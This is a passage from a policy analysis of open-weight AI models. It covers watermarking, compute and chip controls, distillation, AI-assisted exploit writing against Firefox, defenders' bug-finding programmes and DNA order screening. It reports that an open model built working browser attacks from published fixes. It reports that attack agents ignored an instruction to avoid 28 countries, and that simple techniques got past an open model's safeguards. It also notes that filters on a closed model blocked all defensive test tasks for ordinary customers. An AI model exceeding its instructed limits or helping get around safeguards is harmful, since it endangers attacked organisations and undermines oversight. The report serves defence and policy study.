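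The proof applies to attackers who try to remove a watermark. Watermarks can still label the large amount of AI content whose makers never try, which is useful to search engines and to developers who want to keep AI text out of training data.

### Signing what is genuine

Another approach is to certify authentic material instead of marking fakes. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or publisher attach a signed record to a file. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs it with a private key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. Editing software can add its own signed entry to record later changes.

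A fake can look exactly like a photograph and still lack a valid signature. Forging a signature requires the private key or a way to break the cryptography, and more realistic image generation helps with neither. AI that is good at hacking could help someone steal a key from a poorly protected camera, so the method's security still depends somewhat on AI progress.

The same standard can label AI-made files, and Anthropic attaches such records to images that Claude produces. Unlike a photographer who wants to show that a picture is genuine, someone passing off an AI-made image as real wants to remove its record. This is easy because the record is only attached to the file. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a website may discard it when processing an upload.

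Lost records also hurt honest photographers, because a missing signature is weak evidence of fakery when most genuine pictures lack one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news pictures are fake and none of the fakes has a valid signature. The table shows how much an editor could then learn from a missing signature.

| Genuine pictures that arrive with a signature | Unsigned genuine pictures | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
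|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

When 5% of cameras sign their pictures, the editor learns almost nothing from a missing signature, because the share of fakes among unsigned pictures is barely higher than the one in ten among all pictures. If 95% of cameras signed but websites stripped half the records, the result would be close to the middle row. A valid signature is informative in every row, so a newspaper can benefit from signing its own pictures before others do.

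Stolen signing keys are a more serious failure because they let people make false pictures look certified. The organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it, but this also casts doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same key. Even if no key is stolen, a valid signature shows only that a particular device recorded an image, so someone can get a fake picture signed by photographing it on a screen.

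An open generator can't keep a signing key secret, because whoever runs the software can extract the key. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies to protect their signing keys except where secure handling isn't possible, for example when the system runs on a user's own machine.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video so that software can detect them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to *AI Transparency* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Source code and very short outputs are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

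The Commission's voluntary code sets out one way to comply. For images, sound and video, it generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Companies must also offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free.

Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but it doesn't explicitly cover the models inside them. A company that builds an image app on an open model must mark the app's pictures, while a developer that only publishes weights has no clear duty to build in a mark. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the code's first draft suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training. The final version only encourages developers to add watermarking at the model level. That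 change is reasonable because fine-tuning quickly erases such marks, but it leaves privately run models outside the scheme.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The 95 signatories of the section for providers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which publish open models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. These four companies must still mark what their own services generate for users in the EU. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) expects companies that don't sign to face closer scrutiny.

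Someone also has to look for the marks. The law only encourages online platforms to preserve labels, and an expert cited by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, says AI companies will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible to users. Users may not welcome this. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a company survey said they would use ChatGPT less. Now that the largest hosted services have all committed to marking their output, people who strongly object have a new reason to run an open model themselves.

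## Do limits on computing power keep working?

Limits on computing power mostly delay the spread of AI capabilities. Legal thresholds on training computation erode fastest, because developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability. Export controls on chips can keep well-equipped developers ahead of the rest, but they can't deny anyone a particular capability for long. People who download a model's published weights don't need to train it, so the only computing limit they face is the hardware needed to run it. For the largest open models, that barrier probably lasts about a year.

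### Three controls with different aims

The first control is a legal threshold on the computing power used in training, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other duties, but only below this threshold.

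California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. These thresholds determine which developers must explain what they are doing about their models' risks, but they don't stop anyone from training a model.

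Export controls are meant to stop some developers by denying them chips. Since October 2022, the United States has expanded its controls to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for developing and running frontier models, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Under the third control, a cloud company verifies a customer's identity, and perhaps who owns the customer, before renting out computing power. The check is meant to catch people who want to stay anonymous and companies that can't legally buy the chips themselves.

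All three work best against large training runs. Someone who downloads a finished model and changes it needs far less computation. The attack that restored dangerous biology knowledge to the Deep Ignorance models took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold.

### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper to train

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the older estimate, that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The same paper notes that better algorithms in other areas of computing often effectively double the available computing power only every one to two years.

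Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about sixfold. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share the same methods and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the yearly saving:

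exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. If computation adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Two of the Llama families give savings of fourfold and fivefold a year, but the third gives twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

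The table shows how much computation an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need later.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |

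If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, then in two years, matching a model that just crosses the American threshold today will take less than a third of the computation needed to cross the European one. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to divide the American threshold by six every year. After three years it would be about one and a half times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and it would cover a great many developers whose models nobody worries about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about treaties, which is that inspectors must monitor either a growing amount of computing hardware or a large amount from the start. It adds that algorithmic progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

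### Leading models below the line

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already miss many frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used.

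SB 53 applies to a company that has trained any model above the computing threshold, so Anthropic would still be covered even if most of its models fall below it. But the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold, and a newcomer that trained only such models could publish their weights and would have no duties under the law.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not mean all, and that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If, to use his guesses, Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Even on this more reassuring view, the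 threshold has no margin left for the next year's progress.

Training computation is also only a rough guide to which of two models is more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

Limits based on other training measurements have similar problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) summarises Kaplan's reply that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises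 tasks and learns from its successes. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137, before the more capable o3.

Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability test also has an advantage over a count of operations for deciding which open models need scrutiny, because it doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. But a developer can only test a model once it exists, whereas they know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts. A low computation threshold that triggers a capability test would combine the advantages of both. The EU's law leaves some room for this, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above that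 threshold.

### Keeping a lead without denying a capability

Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so more developers can reach it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown, argues that developers with the most computing power can use the same advances to reach new levels. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead, even though they can't keep a fixed capability out of reach.

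The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the lead. If chip controls leave a developer with a tenth of the leaders' training computation but equally good methods, its capability score will be lower by k × ln 10, or about 0.39 when k is 0.168. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 a year, so the delay is about eight months. The delay is six months with the lowest value of k from the three Llama families and ten months with the highest. A hundredfold disadvantage in computation would double the delay.

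A developer with less computing power than the leaders stays the same length of time behind them only if the ratio between their computing power stays the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A developer whose computing power stood still would fall roughly another six months behind each year. Better methods alone would still raise its score by about 0.3 a year, a little over half the frontier's pace, so it would eventually reach every capability the leaders have now, but with a growing delay.

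Developers with little computing power may also gain less from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs and help more in larger ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If such techniques are common, an average measured at the frontier exaggerates how fast small developers catch up. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate of improvement at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it varies.

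Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for chip controls less than the case for thresholds. A threshold counts the operations used to train one model, but developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers. A company can train a leading model with a modest number of operations after using many more in experiments to find out how. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress.

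The usefulness of a lead depends on the harm. In hacking, the leaders' models can find and fix flaws before rivals' models can exploit them, so a lead of eight months can prevent attacks. A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if a better model existed elsewhere, so the lead would help only if someone used those months to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this and argue that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread and should develop defences in the meantime.

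Chip controls matter more for open models than their purpose suggests, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Slowing those companies also slows progress in open models. Chip controls are therefore one of the few safeguards that could lengthen the lag between closed and open models, which would help filters and monitoring on hosted models keep their coverage for longer.

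### Distillation as a substitute for chips

In strict distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, which requires access to those probabilities. A company distilling a rival's closed model usually has only its written answers. The company can train a student on those answers, or ask the rival's model to grade the student's attempts, which scaling01 (2026) also counts as distillation in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

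This saves computation because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. Suppose a model learning by reinforcement needs 1,000 attempts at a hard problem to find one correct solution to learn from. A teacher that solves the problem half the time supplies one in about two attempts. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the student's training figures don't include the computation used to produce the teacher. The savings from distillation therefore come on top of the sixfold saving.

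Distillation gets around all three controls. The student's own training may stay below a legal threshold, no chips cross a border, and the company needs only an account with the teacher's provider. The provider's customer checks and monitoring are then the main obstacle.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in a joint advisory, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July.

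In the same report, an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, whereas two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer. American companies can restore their lead by guarding their accounts better if distillation is the main reason, but if it is only one factor, the Chinese companies deserve more credit and will be harder to slow.

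Public data can't settle whether limits on computing power keep working. scaling01 found that since some time between August and October 2025, the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less computing power. Distillation would explain that, but so would the ease of repeating what others have already worked out, heavy tuning towards public tests, or the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese companies for the comparison. scaling01 concludes that distillation accounts for some of the gain, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

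Only the developers could test distillation's contribution directly, by training the same model with and without the distilled data. A sharp slowdown after American companies cut off the suspect accounts would also be evidence that distillation mattered, but new chip restrictions followed within about two months of the advisory, so the cause of any slowdown would be hard to identify. Distillation shortens the lead that chip controls protect, but however much it contributes, it can't put a company ahead on its own, because the student model needs a teacher model that already has the ability.

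### Chips rented abroad

Chinese developers could avoid the ban on importing advanced chips by renting them in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from doing this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it.

Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. Because chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might end up elsewhere, the rule also requires licences for those shipments, except to American-owned customers. It's too early to see the full effect, since data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible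 restrictions on future exports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster point out that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between connected sites.

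This limit will erode much as the training thresholds do, because better algorithms weaken it. Faster hardware doesn't, since the limit counts chips by their performance. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same capability on those chips in about three and a half months by late 2028. At the older threefold rate, it would take 14 months.

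Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. The licence requirement applies when the exporter knows about the prohibited use, so a Chinese company that rents through a front company could still get access if nobody checks. The chip rule and customer checks therefore share a weakness. Morrison Foerster advise data-centre operators to review how they vet customers.

The rule could slow open models considerably. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. An open model's lag grows until a better open model appears. If each new model trailed by as much as before on its release day, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag and six to the longest, a large change to a lag of four to ten months.

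But Moonshot has an interest in describing the damage as severe, and it may keep some of its access. Amazon and the French company Mistral also publish open models and could fill the gap, since the rule does not restrict their access to chips. The rule would lengthen the lag only to the extent that Chinese open models stay ahead of theirs.

No chip rule affects the models that Chinese companies have already published. The November rule also repeals most of a set of export controls from January 2025, including one on the weights of certain AI models. That control never applied to published weights.

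### The hardware needed to run a model

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, but all of its parameters should ideally fit in fast memory at once. The memory needed for the weights is:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The next table applies this to models of several sizes at 4 bits per parameter, excluding the extra memory needed for the text being processed.

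| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Cards with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 |
| 35 billion | 18 GB | 1, or a top gaming card |

Few people own 18 data-centre cards, but many could afford to rent them. At $4 an hour each, they would cost $72 an hour. Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 cards would cost $256 an hour and provide a faster, more dependable service. Eight newer cards with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the weights, and they fit in a single server.

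Rules aimed at training runs barely affect rentals of this size. Eighteen H100s are about 2% of the limit in the November rule. A customer check would have to cover rentals far below that limit to reach people who run large open models for harmful purposes, and it would then also cover many start-ups and university laboratories.

Some users can avoid renting computing power by keeping most of the model's weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper than graphics card memory but makes the model much slower. This is a poor way to run a hacking agent that needs thousands of steps, but it could be good enough for someone who wants a few detailed answers and can wait.

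The hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls as smaller models improve. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached one such level in July 2025, and a model that runs on a gaming card matched it seven months later. If that step takes seven months again, a home user could have a model as good as Kimi K3 by February 2027. But the earlier step needed only a sevenfold reduction in size, from 235 billion parameters to 35 billion, while matching Kimi K3 would need an 80-fold reduction. At the same rate of compression, this would take about 16 months, until November 2027. Both estimates extrapolate from a single case, and neither allows for the weakness of small models on long tasks.

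Even after a capability fits on a home computer, computing power limits how much someone can do with it. A person with one card can run only a few copies of a model, while a large fraud or hacking campaign may need thousands working at once. scaling01 makes the same point about countries, arguing that more and newer chips let them run more copies at higher speed. Extra computation can also improve a model's answers, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Computing power will soon stop limiting an attacker who needs one good answer, but one who wants to target thousands of companies at once will still need to rent a data centre from someone.

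## Which defences outside the model hold or improve?

Software updates and DNA screening work against attackers whether they run open models at home or use hosted ones. Software defences improve where developers can fix flaws and deliver the fixes within days, but better open models favour the attacker where updates take months or never arrive. DNA screening can catch most AI-redesigned sequences once its software is updated, but some suppliers don't screen at all. Vaccines, clean air and disease surveillance protect people whatever model an attacker used.

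### How an open model used Firefox's own fixes

Publishing the fix for a security flaw can reveal the flaw to attackers. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, publishes changes to Firefox's code before it ships them to users. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one can work out what was wrong and attack users who don't have the fix yet. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its delivery the patch gap.

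In their October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, Ament and colleagues tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could exploit this gap. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the researchers gave the model the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public by the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet, and it then worked without further help. It had to recognise which changes concerned security and choose which flaws to use. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

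GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the tests in total, partly to build a realistic offline environment, so a first attack could cost much more than a later one. No provider blocked the work, although the researchers had described it to the model as a security exercise.

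The published fixes alone weren't enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. Every attack on those versions also needed a second flaw, which nobody had made public, to get past Firefox's other protections. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

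Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to, when few people had the skill to work out a flaw from a finished program. Anthropic gave 21 security fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview. The model built eight complete attacks from them, the same number as it built from 18 fixes for open-source Firefox. Nobody has published the same test with an open model, but Barry estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to seven months on hacking.

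### How much safe time is left

A user is exposed from the moment an attack exists until the fix is installed:

exposed time = time from publication to installation − time from publication to a working attack

The table applies this to four invented systems. It compares an attacker who needs 30 days with one who needs two days, the time limit Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3.

| Invented system | Days until the fix is installed | Days exposed, 30-day attack | Days exposed, two-day attack |
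|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, fix kept private until release | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Browser, fix published a week early | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Company server updated every quarter | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| Factory machine that can't be updated | Never | All days after day 30 | All days after day 2 |

The second browser changes most, because installing every update promptly used to keep its users safe and no longer does. The company server was already exposed for most of the quarter, so faster attacks add less to its risk from any one skilled attacker. But it now faces many more attackers, because work that once took scarce expertise now costs about $1,000.

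Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, and advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects, whose volunteers often discuss and test changes in public.

Secrecy can also fail before a fix is released. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes repairing a flaw in a widely shared piece of web software. Minutes after the proposed fix became public, Madhavapeddy's web server logged requests that matched the flaw. The timing might be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly look for flaws of this common type. But Madhavapeddy's AI agents could also find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, without seeing the fix.

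At least one attacker has already used an open model in this way on a large scale. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a campaign against a print-management program that began on 31 August. One operator directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools.

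The agents also ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. A company that installs security updates once a month would have been vulnerable to this campaign for weeks.

### Defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them

Defenders have used the same abilities to repair software on a scale they couldn't before. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox during 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla rated 180 of these as serious flaws that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger. Some of the flaws its AI tools found were 15 or 20 years old.

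Earlier models produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's newer system lets the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, so it can discard the ones it can't reproduce. People still had to fix the flaws it could reproduce, and more than 100 contributed code. Even so, GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions that Ament and colleagues tried that autumn. Removing hundreds of flaws makes an attack harder to build, but the few that remain are enough for an attacker to use.

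Most software has far fewer people working on it. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source projects since before Mythos Preview was announced in April. Its public dashboard shows its progress as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
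| Acknowledged by the projects | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The projects had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so the stages aren't a strict sequence, and some of those reports may be false alarms.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, only 15 more than in September. The company's researcher, Patrick Garrity, calls this a staggering failure. That is too harsh for the total, since Anthropic's dashboard shows almost three times as many repairs and Garrity's own list has 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. More than 60% of the ledger's entries appeared in the last two months, so many projects have had little time to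 respond. But 15 new repairs in two months is very few, even if the ledger is somewhat out of date.

The ledger also contains about 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Garrity counts these against the project, though a duplicate can mean that somebody else has already found and fixed the flaw. It can also mean several people are finding the same flaws independently, in which case attackers probably can too. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Perhaps most of the flaws weren't useful to them, or the fixes came in time.

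Checking reports is now a large part of the work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Anthropic's programme, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. That is far worse than the dashboard's 94% confirmation rate, but curl is one unusually well-examined program, and the 94% applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed.

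Stenberg's analysis used a free scanner that Anthropic had launched in October for open-source projects that request it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's capacity to check findings is the bottleneck. The scanner relieves that bottleneck mainly by passing the checking on to the projects, so it will help projects with paid staff more than those run by one volunteer.

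### How long a repair takes

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects had been fixed by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

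Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report, agree that the flaw is real and publish a new version. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

AI can write the repairs too, but somebody has to check them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites warnings from the security companies 1Password and Veracode that AI-written repairs can introduce new flaws. A hurried repair could therefore leave users worse off, especially in software that few people understand well.

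Users also take time to install a fix after it is released. Anthropic's dashboard leaves out this delay because it counts a flaw as repaired once the project releases a fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the rating agency Moody's had found that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch. If so, an attack that takes two days to build can be useful for most of those three months.

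The extra work is already straining the people who respond to attacks. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that the Wall Street Journal reported had stretched emergency response teams. Lambert thinks the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. That may be right over a few years, but an attacker can start more copies of a model in minutes, and defenders can't train skilled responders even in weeks.

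### A head start for trusted defenders

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, began in April with about 50 organisations. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the first group had about four months of early access before then and the second had about two.

The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, The Hacker News reports. Anthropic expects the true number to be higher because only some partners answered its survey. Protection, however, depends on how many repairs users had installed by August, and no comparable figure exists for that. Mozilla evidently used the months it had well. Open-source projects had repaired only one in eight reported flaws by November, so they did not repair most of theirs in time.

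A head start helps only the organisations that receive it. The schools in the print-management attack depended on someone else to write the repair and then had to install it themselves within days. Giving early access to the suppliers of widely used software therefore protects more people than giving it to the same number of large companies that want to check their own systems.

Z.ai also used staged access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. The weights were public before the end of the month, so the partners' head start lasted weeks at most.

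Early access can remain useful even after an open model catches up, because the filters on closed models also block defenders' work. On the hacking test CyScenarioBench, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 tasks for an ordinary customer. They blocked 46 for customers vetted for defensive work and none for those vetted to carry out authorised test attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on GLM-5.3, an open model, in 64% to 100% of attempts. Without a vetting scheme, a careful security team would face more obstacles than a criminal using an open model.

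Defenders can also use the open models. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models at turning flaws into attacks. If that pattern holds, open models could be more useful to defenders, who mainly need to find flaws, than to attackers, who also have to exploit them. But a developer's tests of its own model are weak evidence, and GLM-5.3 broke six versions of Firefox, which shows that it can both find and exploit flaws.

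### Who gains and who loses

The advantage depends mostly on how quickly a repair can reach the machines that need it. The owner of a web service that runs on the owner's computers can repair it for everybody at once. Phones and browsers that update themselves are the next fastest to repair. In all these systems, attackers lose the use of each flaw that AI finds before they do, and the period of exposure can be a few days or less.

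Hospital scanners, factory controllers and old routers are harder to update. Some can't be switched off to install an update, others need to be certified again after any change, and many come from companies that no longer support them. Better AI for defenders doesn't help machines that can't install the fixes it produces. When a supplier repairs the same flaw in a newer product, the published fix can also show attackers how to break into the old one.

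The owners of such machines can still make an attack harder by disconnecting the machines from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping records that reveal an intruder. Anthropic recommends strengthening these measures because they don't depend on any one fix arriving in time. A stolen password alone won't get an attacker past a well-designed second login step, whichever model wrote the phishing message.

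Protection built into the design of a program works similarly. Security researchers once escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering basic objects that other code relied on. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable instead of fixing each case separately. When Mozilla later used AI models to search Firefox for vulnerabilities, its logs showed the models trying this route many times and failing. Such a change takes longer than fixing one bug, but it also stops attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

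Mozilla also plans to have AI check each code change as programmers submit it. Flaws caught then never reach users, so there is no patch gap. New software could benefit a lot from this, even if the backlog of flaws in old software takes years to clear. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall, and the evidence so far is consistent with the answer varying by system.

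### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer is only a string of letters. Making anything from it usually requires physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a close match, an expert examines the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The company doesn't need to know whether the customer used a hosted model, an open model or a textbook.

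The comparison works well for natural sequences but can miss a redesigned one. Proteins are chains of small building blocks, and different chains can fold into similar shapes and do similar jobs. AI design tools, many of them open, can propose a chain that differs greatly from the original but might still do the same job. Screening software that looks for similar letters may then find no match.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft, used open design tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. The programs did not reliably detect the altered versions. The researchers reported the flaw confidentially to the software's makers and worked with them on updates before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely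 to work.

The remaining 3% or so still got through. The researchers made none of the proteins, so this figure relies on computer predictions of which versions would work. Many of the missed ones might be harmless. But the updates were tested on the output of 2023-era design tools, and better tools may produce working proteins that look even less like the originals. Screening therefore needs repeated updates as new generators come out, as does the detection of AI-written text. Screening has the advantage that a company can update its software for all future orders at once.

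### Suppliers that don't screen

The larger weakness is that some companies don't screen orders. If the companies that screen received 80% of dangerous orders and caught 97% of those, they would miss 2.4% of all dangerous orders, and another 20% would go unscreened. The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why getting more companies to screen would help most.

| Invented case | Coverage | Share caught | Protection |
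|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 97% | 78% |
| Better software | 80% | 99% | 79% |
| More companies screen | 95% | 97% | 92% |

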